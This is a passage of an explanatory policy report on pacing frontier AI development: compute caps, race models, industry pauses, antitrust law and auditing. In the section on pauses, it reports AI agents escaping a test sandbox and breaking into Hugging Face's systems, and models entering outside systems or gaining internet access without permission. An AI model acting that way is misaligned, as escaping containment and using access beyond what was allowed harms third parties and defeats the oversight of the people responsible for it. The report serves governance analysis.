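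In the model, better AI makes AI research more productive, which in turn produces better AI. This loop sustains itself if each cycle is stronger than the last. Based on the available estimates, that requires one additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by more than 15 percent.

For comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on productivity when it came out in February 2025. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

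$$4^{1/16} = 1.09$$

or 9 percent per point. That is below the threshold, and the engineers' answers probably overstate the gain. But the gain per point has been increasing, so an average over the whole period may understate its current value.

Another result in Cunningham and colleagues' paper suggests that existing chips can't yet support unlimited automated research. When AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they quickly found cheap improvements but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers' returns fell much more slowly. The result covers only one kind of task, and newer agents may do better.

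In September 2026, the evidence slightly favoured the assumption behind the delay estimates, that progress still depends on growing compute. Under that assumption, a freeze on compute growth would delay AI development by a year or more. The delay could be much shorter if AI agents learned to do most of the research with the chips already installed.

### Measured inputs and assumed ones

The table shows where the main inputs to the estimates come from.

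| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth of a leading developer | Doubling every 6 months | Assumed; OpenAI's recent growth matches it |
| Research share before a cap | 50% to 64% | Assumed; OpenAI's share was about half in 2025 |
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Forecasters' judgement |
| Research elasticity in Gan's model | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Elasticity behind the sixfold slowdown | Not a single figure | Poll of AI researchers |
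| Response of time horizon to training compute | Roughly constant | Measured on two model families |
| Part of OpenAI's research compute used for experiments, 2024 | About 90% | Estimated from spending |
| How well researchers can replace compute | Unknown | One study, inconclusive |

Of the inputs that matter most, compute growth is the best supported and the elasticity is the least. OpenAI devotes a large share of its compute to experiments, which shows that it considers them valuable, but not how much slower it would progress with half as many.

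Cost shares give a rough indication of how much research effort depends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's share of the cost equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by one percent. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries. That leaves at most two-thirds for compute, so its elasticity would be no higher than about 0.67. This is compatible with Gan's 0.5, but research effort is not the same as progress, and the cost estimate dates from 2024. The mix of inputs is changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

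Developers could measure the elasticity much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with double the compute, double the researchers, or double both.

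## Restraint by the leading developers

A developer can cut the share of its compute that it spends on research at any time, without a new law or a shortage of chips. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers said that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, but they ordered only short pauses. They may still have been sincere, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and removes only part of the danger. It can therefore want the whole industry to slow down without slowing down itself.

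### A race among three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs go through the takeoff period described above, and each chooses its own research share. A lab benefits from arriving early because income that comes sooner is worth more and a head start improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, such as market leadership. But speed leaves safety researchers less time to learn before models become very capable, which raises the risk of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe at one lab ruins all three.

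Let $V$ be the amount of danger that one more month of delay removes. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under a common rule on research shares, a delay changes nobody's chance of winning and costs only a month's interest, $r$. The labs as a group gain from waiting another month if

$$V > r$$

A lab that decides alone faces a different choice. With $N$ labs, its own delay removes only $V/N$ of the danger, and it also falls behind in the contest. It gains from waiting only if

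$$\frac{V}{N} > r + \kappa\pi\,\frac{N-1}{N}, \quad\text{or}\quad V > Nr + \kappa\pi(N-1)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Gan sets $r$ at 0.25 percent, $\kappa$ at 7.5 percent and $\pi$ at one half. Under a common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.25 percent. For a racing lab, it must remove more than 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent, or 33 times as much.

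Each month of delay removes less danger than the one before, so the labs slow down until $V$ falls to their threshold. Gan calculates the point at which that happens.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
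| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan chose $\kappa$ so that three labs would race at the assumed research share of 50 percent. With this value, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The model therefore shows how much a lead must improve a lab's odds to explain such a race, but Gan has no market data to confirm that the effect is that large.

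The 69-month figure is even more hypothetical. A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete halt, and the calculation assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which is about a 2,900-fold increase over 69 months. The rule that allows a year's delay is closer to what people have proposed, and it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### If the danger is smaller

The 75 percent probability of catastrophe is also an input, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and repeats the calculation with 25 percent, adjusting the other inputs so that the labs still race through the period in 18 months.

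At 25 percent, the best common rule sets the research share at 0.72 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. The takeoff period would then last about 48 months, by the arrival formula in the previous section. A racing lab's threshold is 6.9 times the common rule's, down from 33 times in the earlier case. The labs still go much faster than they would choose to collectively, but a common rule now removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

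The reason for racing changes too. At 75 percent, removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but only 39 percent if each lab already counts all the danger its own research adds. The average of the two is 65 percent. At 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, so more of the gap comes from labs ignoring the danger to one another.

Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. In the model, if the risk is below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize for speed. At 10 percent, a common rule would still slow them, because a month's delay at full speed lowers the risk by 0.63 percentage points, well above the 0.25 points lost by waiting. At 5 percent, the same delay lowers the risk by 0.31 points, which barely justifies slowing down.

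### What one lab achieves alone

Gan also models one lab slowing down while the other two respond in their own interest. The table uses the 75 percent case. The arrival times in the third column follow from his formula.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Rivals arrive after (months) | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 | 68% | 52% |
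| 5% | 44% | 18.7 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 | 57% | 6% |

Even if one lab almost stops its research, the first labs arrive only two months later than they otherwise would. This reduces the risk by somewhat more than a quarter as much as a common rule would, because it nearly removes one of the three sources of danger. But the restrained lab arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent.

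The rivals slow a little in this example because a month's lead is worth slightly less with one competitor out of contention. When one of $N$ labs slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times each lab's other stake. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The threshold is three times the other stake for three labs, which is exactly the value Gan uses, and eight times for four labs.

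Restraint might also spread by example, which the model leaves out. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in August 2026 that the situation had become too dangerous for anyone at a frontier lab to do capabilities research, and that each person or lab that stopped would make it easier for others to stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz did not think the situation was that dangerous yet, but he was less confident of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

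### More labs, and open publication

Adding labs makes each one race harder, because each has more rivals to beat and takes into account a smaller part of the danger. In the table of races, going from two labs to four raises the research share from 11 to 95 percent, the highest the model allows. The table assumes that a new lab divides the same total danger into smaller parts. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

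Concentration therefore supports the argument for slowing AI in two ways. With fewer developers, a common rule is easier to agree on, and the race is weaker even if they never agree. However, the model gives every lab its own compute, whereas a real newcomer would take some of its chips from the existing labs. Gan cites a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which the industry's total resources are fixed and adding labs still shifts effort towards speed.

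If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the race could slow without any agreement on speed. No lab could gain a lead by racing. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so it would add danger everywhere and the lab would bear its full share of the consequences. In the model, total research then falls to the same 0.06 percent as under a common rule.

Publication would have a weaker effect in practice than in the model. A lab that delayed publication by some months, or kept part of its research private, would regain a lead. Foreign developers, which the model leaves out, would also read the findings. The result shows how much of the race depends on secrecy, but not that openly releasing today's models slows development.

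### What the industry called for in 2026

The letter that more than 1,200 employees signed, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, a chief scientist at Meta.

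The signatories disagreed about what should follow. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms before the government stepped in. The number of signatures is good evidence that people at these companies want to be able to slow AI development, but weaker evidence that they want to slow it now.

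Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the essay's three steps.

1. Frontier companies give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to their systems and training. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that shows a certain dangerous ability might have to pass safety checks before its developer could continue. The limits could also cover training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.
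3. Governments, including authoritarian ones, coordinate worldwide and inspect one another's compliance.

A company can take the first step alone, but evaluators do not by themselves slow development. The second step resembles Gan's common rule. According to Business Standard, Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to show how they might fail.

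Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his proposal that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward". He had already proposed a standards body that could test models and, if the risks became severe, coordinate a slowdown.

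Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). None of the five committed his company to a particular speed.

### How long the pauses lasted

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without permission, Business Standard reports. Both companies then paused some of their work, as OpenAI described in *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

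| Developer | When | What stopped | How long | Did rivals slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some reinforcement learning; its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | Anthropic restricted some training after its own incidents |
| Anthropic | August | Outside cybersecurity tests; riskier training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI had paused after its own incident |
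| OpenAI | 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | No rival announced a matching pause |
| Anthropic | November | Main training of its next model; smaller research continued | At least six weeks | Too early to tell |

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. They found unknown software flaws and routes to the internet, which OpenAI closed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from an earlier review. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators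 had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The 11-day pause was short but had a practical use. It probably had little effect on the frontier, since a typical record-setting model leads for about seven weeks. Anthropic's November pause is a better test of whether a leading developer will accept a real loss of time.

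Developers have found it difficult to keep promises to pause when rivals might continue. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its safety procedures. It dropped the promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI said in 2025 that it would halt development at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards. In August 2026, when OpenAI was treating its Astra model as possibly critical, Senator Bernie Sanders cited both promises and one by Meta in demanding that the companies pause. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, but did not agree to a longer stop.

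*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic has publicly said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead also notes that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

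### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
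- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

*Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central opinion piece that accuses the companies of writing rules to suit themselves, reports that the text is 308 words long and contains no deadlines, penalties or named auditors. The text does not address how fast the companies may develop AI.

Because the companies remain free to choose their research shares, Gan expects the Accord not to slow the race. The Accord might still reduce risk by increasing safety work. In his model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. The labs respond by raising their research share to 75 percent, which removes some of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the probability is 4.1 percent.

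The model does not account for what auditors might discover. OpenAI paused in September because it found a specific failure, and an outside auditor who found another could prompt another pause. But each company would still decide for itself how long to pause.

### Why an agreement to slow may be illegal

A binding agreement among the companies would come closer to a common rule, but it might break US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including plain agreements between competitors to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Holland & Knight warn that a pacing agreement could fall into this group because the companies would be limiting the quantity, quality or pace of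 what they produce.

A safety motive might not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by telling the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The court rejected the argument because Congress based the Sherman Act on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry cannot decide otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the industry, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to rely on that leniency.

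*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities, and that a failed test at one company should lead others to pause similar work. It described four versions of this arrangement, and Felstead's analysis implies that each carries a different legal risk.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
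| Developers agree to pause under set conditions | High, possibly illegal *per se* |
| Each developer has a contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| A law requires developers to test and pause | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The first version carries the least legal risk and, according to Gan's numbers, is the least effective. A company can make its promise more credible by accepting inspections, warning its competitors and agreeing to penalties, but these steps are also evidence of an agreement.

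On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

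The plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are false. They treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway. But he may have meant something narrower, since AP reports him as saying that OpenAI did not need a new law or an exemption before addressing AI safety. He is probably right about work a company does alone and sharing technical warnings. Whether the talks with rivals went beyond that will matter much more to the case than the executives' public agreement that AI should slow down.

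### Safe harbours and proposed remedies

Existing antitrust protections cover cooperation on safety better than they cover agreements to slow development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to judge qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by the rule of reason. A project in which rivals jointly test models might qualify, but a promise only to develop new models more slowly probably would not, because it involves no joint work.

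In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. AI developers could use this guidance as a model for sharing warnings about flaws or misuse. But it does not settle whether they may coordinate release dates, training investment or the pace of research, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

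*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspected that the companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said that genuine safety cooperation was already legal without an exemption.

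The Justice Department has been more open to giving guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, invited frontier labs to bring him specific concerns. The department can state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded rejected a formal exemption, and that many of them welcomed guidance of this kind.

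Antitrust guidance would help with joint testing and warnings. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even such useful cooperation. Guidance would reassure developers less about agreeing to a slowdown. An agency can promise not to sue, but judges do not have to follow its view, and consumers and state attorneys general can still sue.

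The policy analyst Samuel Hammond proposed a stronger arrangement, modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. An industry consortium would receive narrow antitrust protection to share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays. The government would have to decide how much delay the protection covered. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to any waiver that let a few companies with similar commercial interests write the rules.

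Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by requiring all frontier developers to stop or slow down under stated conditions. Felstead considered this the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June that such a law was near. The law would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes a passage in which Amodei, for this reason, called regulation of all US frontier developers the most effective method of pacing.

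## Caps on research compute and how they would be checked

A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would have to define what they must do less of, and someone would have to check that they complied. Larsen and Dean proposed a detailed way to do this in November 2026. Developers would regularly publish how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would verify the figures. The developers would then lower the share that goes to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean wrote the plan quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

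### From a log of every job to a published figure

The disclosure part of the plan works as follows.

1. The developer logs every job that runs on its chips, in chip-hours. Each entry records who ran the job, when, and on what kind of chip. Entries for research jobs also link to the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents they started. Entries for finished models record which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the output feeds into training.
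2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability research and everything else.
4. The developer estimates how much compute was idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in service.
5. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error.
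6. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The conversion matters because developers use several generations of chips. A GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so a developer with 100,000 GB200s and 253,000 H100s has about half its compute in each. If it ran all its capability research on the GB200s and the disclosure counted chips, research would appear to take 28 percent of its compute instead of 50. Ratios based on peak speed remove most of this error, although a developer could still understate its research share slightly by doing research on chips that outperform their rating.

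Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the developer had classified as something other than capability research. Larger projects would be more likely to appear. If a fraction $q$ of this compute really went to capability research, the chance that at least one such project turned up in the sample would be

$$1 - (1-q)^{30}$$

The chance that auditors find mislabelled compute in a sample is 96 percent if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but only 45 percent if a fiftieth is. Checking a fresh sample at each of four disclosures would raise the 45 percent to 91 percent. Auditors would catch fewer cases in practice, because a developer could describe a project misleadingly.

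Larsen and Dean want the figures to appear where false statements have legal consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that large developers must publish under California's SB 53 and move to financial disclosures as soon as possible. Anthropic could make the move now because its shares are publicly traded, but OpenAI could not until it goes public.

### Moving compute from research to customers

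Once the disclosures work, a company or a regulator can set a lower research share. The proposal gives this example, in percent of one developer's compute.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Serving customers, with the data reused for training | 2 | 1 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
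| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The reused customer data counts towards capability, so the capability total falls from 66 to 20 percent. A developer with 1.74 million H100e, OpenAI's estimated size at the end of 2025, would move about 780,000 H100e out of capability research. If its total compute doubled every six months, its capability research would return to the old absolute level in about ten months. The estimate of a one-year delay assumes a 15 percent cap, which is slightly stricter than this example.

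### Work that is hard to classify

Much research makes models both safer and more capable. For example, a method for detecting when a model cheats on programming tests makes the model more trustworthy and gives developers a better signal for training it to program. Larsen and Dean would count all the work on such a method as capability research.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives a more detailed definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that experts agree on how to apply, and they want restrictions based on it to slow progress even when companies relabel their work. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet both aims, but they exclude some safety work and product development so that companies can still use compute to improve safety and the public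 can still use the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than exempt useful capability research. They would largely ignore activities that need very little compute.

That last choice fits a cap on compute, but many of the past discoveries in Barnett's catalogue needed very little compute, and researchers could keep finding such methods under almost any cap. The strict treatment of mixed work also has a drawback, because safety research that happens to improve models would compete with ordinary capability research for the same 15 percent.

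A developer can serve a customer today, store the conversation and train on it next year, so a log entry that was true when it was made can become false. Larsen and Dean's plan counts customer traffic as capability compute if the developer trains on it, even after paraphrasing it. The same group's *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) preferred a ban, under which developers would agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from anyone else. A ban is easier to check, because any such data in a training set is a violation and nobody has to trace how much compute produced it.

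Neither rule fully covers data that a developer generates before the cap begins. Some customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no transcripts. Auditors could see how much text such a customer's jobs processed but could not read it, and a partner company could use such an account to do the developer's research.

### Compute outside the log

According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), a complete check requires auditors to verify both that the compute they can see does what the developer claims and that the developer has no other compute. Auditors need to rule out other compute to check almost any limit on AI research, because a developer can use unmonitored chips to break any rule. It could also rent chips through another firm, or use a competitor's publicly available model to do research that it is not allowed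 to do with its own.

The effect of hiding compute depends on the rule. One percent of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100 equivalents, enough for a large training run. Hiding that much could defeat a ban on training new models, but under a 15 percent cap on research compute, it would only raise the actual share used for research to 16 percent.

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of a developer's total compute, a developer under a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent. In Gan's formula, with an initial share of 64 percent, the delay would then be 6.8 months instead of 9.1, so the cap would lose about a quarter of its effect.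 That is tolerable if the 6 percent estimate is right, but nobody has yet tested the estimate on a company that was trying to cheat.

### Auditors and cloud owners

Concentration makes the caps much easier to check, because five teams of auditors could cover most frontier research in the United States. The AI Futures Project wants the auditors to work inside the companies with the same access as a privileged employee. METR already has similar access at Anthropic.

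Because there are so few companies, auditors also depend on them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An expert panel advising the state recommended licensing auditors and considering whether officials should assign them to companies. Auditors assigned by the state would have less reason to please the companies they check.

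When developers rent chips, the cloud owners have an independent record of use, because they need to know how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, to bill them. If Amazon's and Google's records for Anthropic add up to more chip-hours than Anthropic's own log, some compute is missing from the log. Anthropic also rents from Microsoft and SpaceX and uses its own software to distribute work across all its suppliers' chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. An auditor would therefore need records from at least four companies, which is still manageable.

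Cloud providers may also be able to detect when a customer splits a large job into small ones to stay below a legal limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, develops a detection method using realistic assumptions about what providers can observe. But a provider's records show the size and pattern of a job better than its purpose, so they could reveal a hidden training run more easily than capability research presented as safety work.

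The November 2026 export rule already gives data-centre owners a similar role abroad. An owner that doesn't answer questions about its customers' identities counts as potentially in violation, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A domestic cap could also rely on data-centre owners, who would rent chips only to developers that accept audits.

Cloud records help less with developers that own their chips. Google owns DeepMind and is also its cloud provider, and Meta and SpaceXAI run many of their own data centres. Auditors would have to compare these developers' declared chip inventories with chip makers' sales and with electricity use. Anthropic is also moving towards more direct control of its computing. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, partners provide the buildings and power while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself, partly to depend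 less on suppliers that compete with it.

### Other ways to limit research

A cap on capability research requires someone to decide which work counts as capability research. The AI Futures Project's August proposal tried to avoid much of this difficulty by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. In its main example, 70 percent goes to customers and 25 percent to safety research that must be published. Developers would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the safety compute for capability research would therefore pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat.

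If companies had to publish their safety experiments, they would keep their best methods out of them and so learn less about their real models. The group suggested starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research, and raising it once the rules worked. In its forecast, the group assumed that the 25 percent for safety would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of direct research, so a nominal 5 percent cap would in effect be a 10 percent cap.

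The August proposal also included a limit on which AI models could do research. Developers could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier, which would delay when a new model could help build its successor. The rule would slow research only slightly while AI contributes little to it, but much more once AI does most of the work. Compared with a minimum allocation, it therefore permits faster progress early on and slower progress later. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

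In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag works better over the long term. A lag is no simpler to enforce than a cap, because auditors would need the same complete record of compute to make sure that no newer model was helping with research anywhere in the company.

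A fixed cap also gains much of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but slowing down matters most when they are strong. The AI Futures Project therefore considered limiting risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep it below a threshold such as 1 percent a month. Even that is a very high risk, because three companies at the limit would together reach a 40 percent chance of causing a takeover in about 17 months. The estimates would also depend heavily on the assessors' judgement, so companies could press for lower ones and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is cruder but harder to abuse in these ways.

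The Institute for Progress would have the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. The government would intervene only if a company crossed a threshold, by encouraging it to move compute and staff from that work to customers, new applications or research that makes automation safer. Progress could still be much faster than today.

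This approach avoids an unnecessary slowdown if the danger never appears, and people who disagree about the danger might still agree on a threshold. But the institute has not set the thresholds, and it concedes that the government is poorly equipped to measure how fast the risks are changing. If capabilities jumped suddenly, officials might not learn that a company had crossed a threshold until the dangerous work was complete. Most of the institute's proposals are meant to prepare for that moment. They include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, and an industry consortium to build a data centre whose workloads outsiders can fully verify.

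Thresholds on training compute are the simplest of these designs, and the only one that governments have written into law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same number and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that developers can estimate training compute in advance and regulators can verify it afterwards. They recommend using a threshold to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, because training compute is only a rough measure of risk.

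A ban on training above a compute threshold would miss most research, because most experiments would fall below any threshold meant for the largest models. Lifland warns that if developers kept improving their methods while waiting to train, progress could come in a burst when training resumed. Other countries could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

### Who could order a cap

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to slow down "with essentially no further preparation". That claim is technically plausible for a simple pause, but legally doubtful. The group accepts that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may need a new law. One reader of its blog objected that the Constitution does not let a president create a new regulatory system by declaring a national emergency.

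The federal government's clearest powers over AI chips concern exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security can stop a chip from going to Malaysia, but its rule on rented compute does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in Virginia. Three bills that a House committee passed in 2026 would write chip export controls into law, require location tracking on exported chips and press allies to match US controls on chipmaking machines, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. None of these measures would limit what an American developer does with chips in the United States.

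The Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industrial production for national defence, is the most likely basis for a federal order without new legislation. Biden's order used it to demand information about large training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Forbidding a company to use most of its computers for research would go much further than requiring a report. Companies could challenge such an order in court, and a long case might use up much of the time the cap was meant to gain.

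A statute would be much safer than an agreement between companies, which might violate antitrust law. Congress could define the cap, require disclosures, give auditors access and set penalties.

California is closer to passing one. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give the state the power to cap the use of AI to develop AI, along with independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The state would hold the cap in reserve. The experts wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately". AI Special Session's campaign page *Newsom* calls for the legislature to overrule them.

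State senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on pacing AI development. Newsom planned an executive order in December so that state agencies could prepare for new AI laws before the legislature passed them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The order could speed up later enforcement, but the power to impose a cap would still depend on the legislature and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to work quickly on independent verification and shutdown authority.

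### Whether a cap would pay for more chips

Moving compute to customers makes a cap cheaper for developers, and it may also give them money to buy more chips. In the example, the compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, or by a factor of 2.7. If prices stayed the same and customers bought all of it, revenue would rise by the same factor. More supply would probably lower prices, however. If $\eta$ is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent, revenue changes by a factor of roughly

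$$\left(\frac{51}{19}\right)^{1 - 1/\eta}$$

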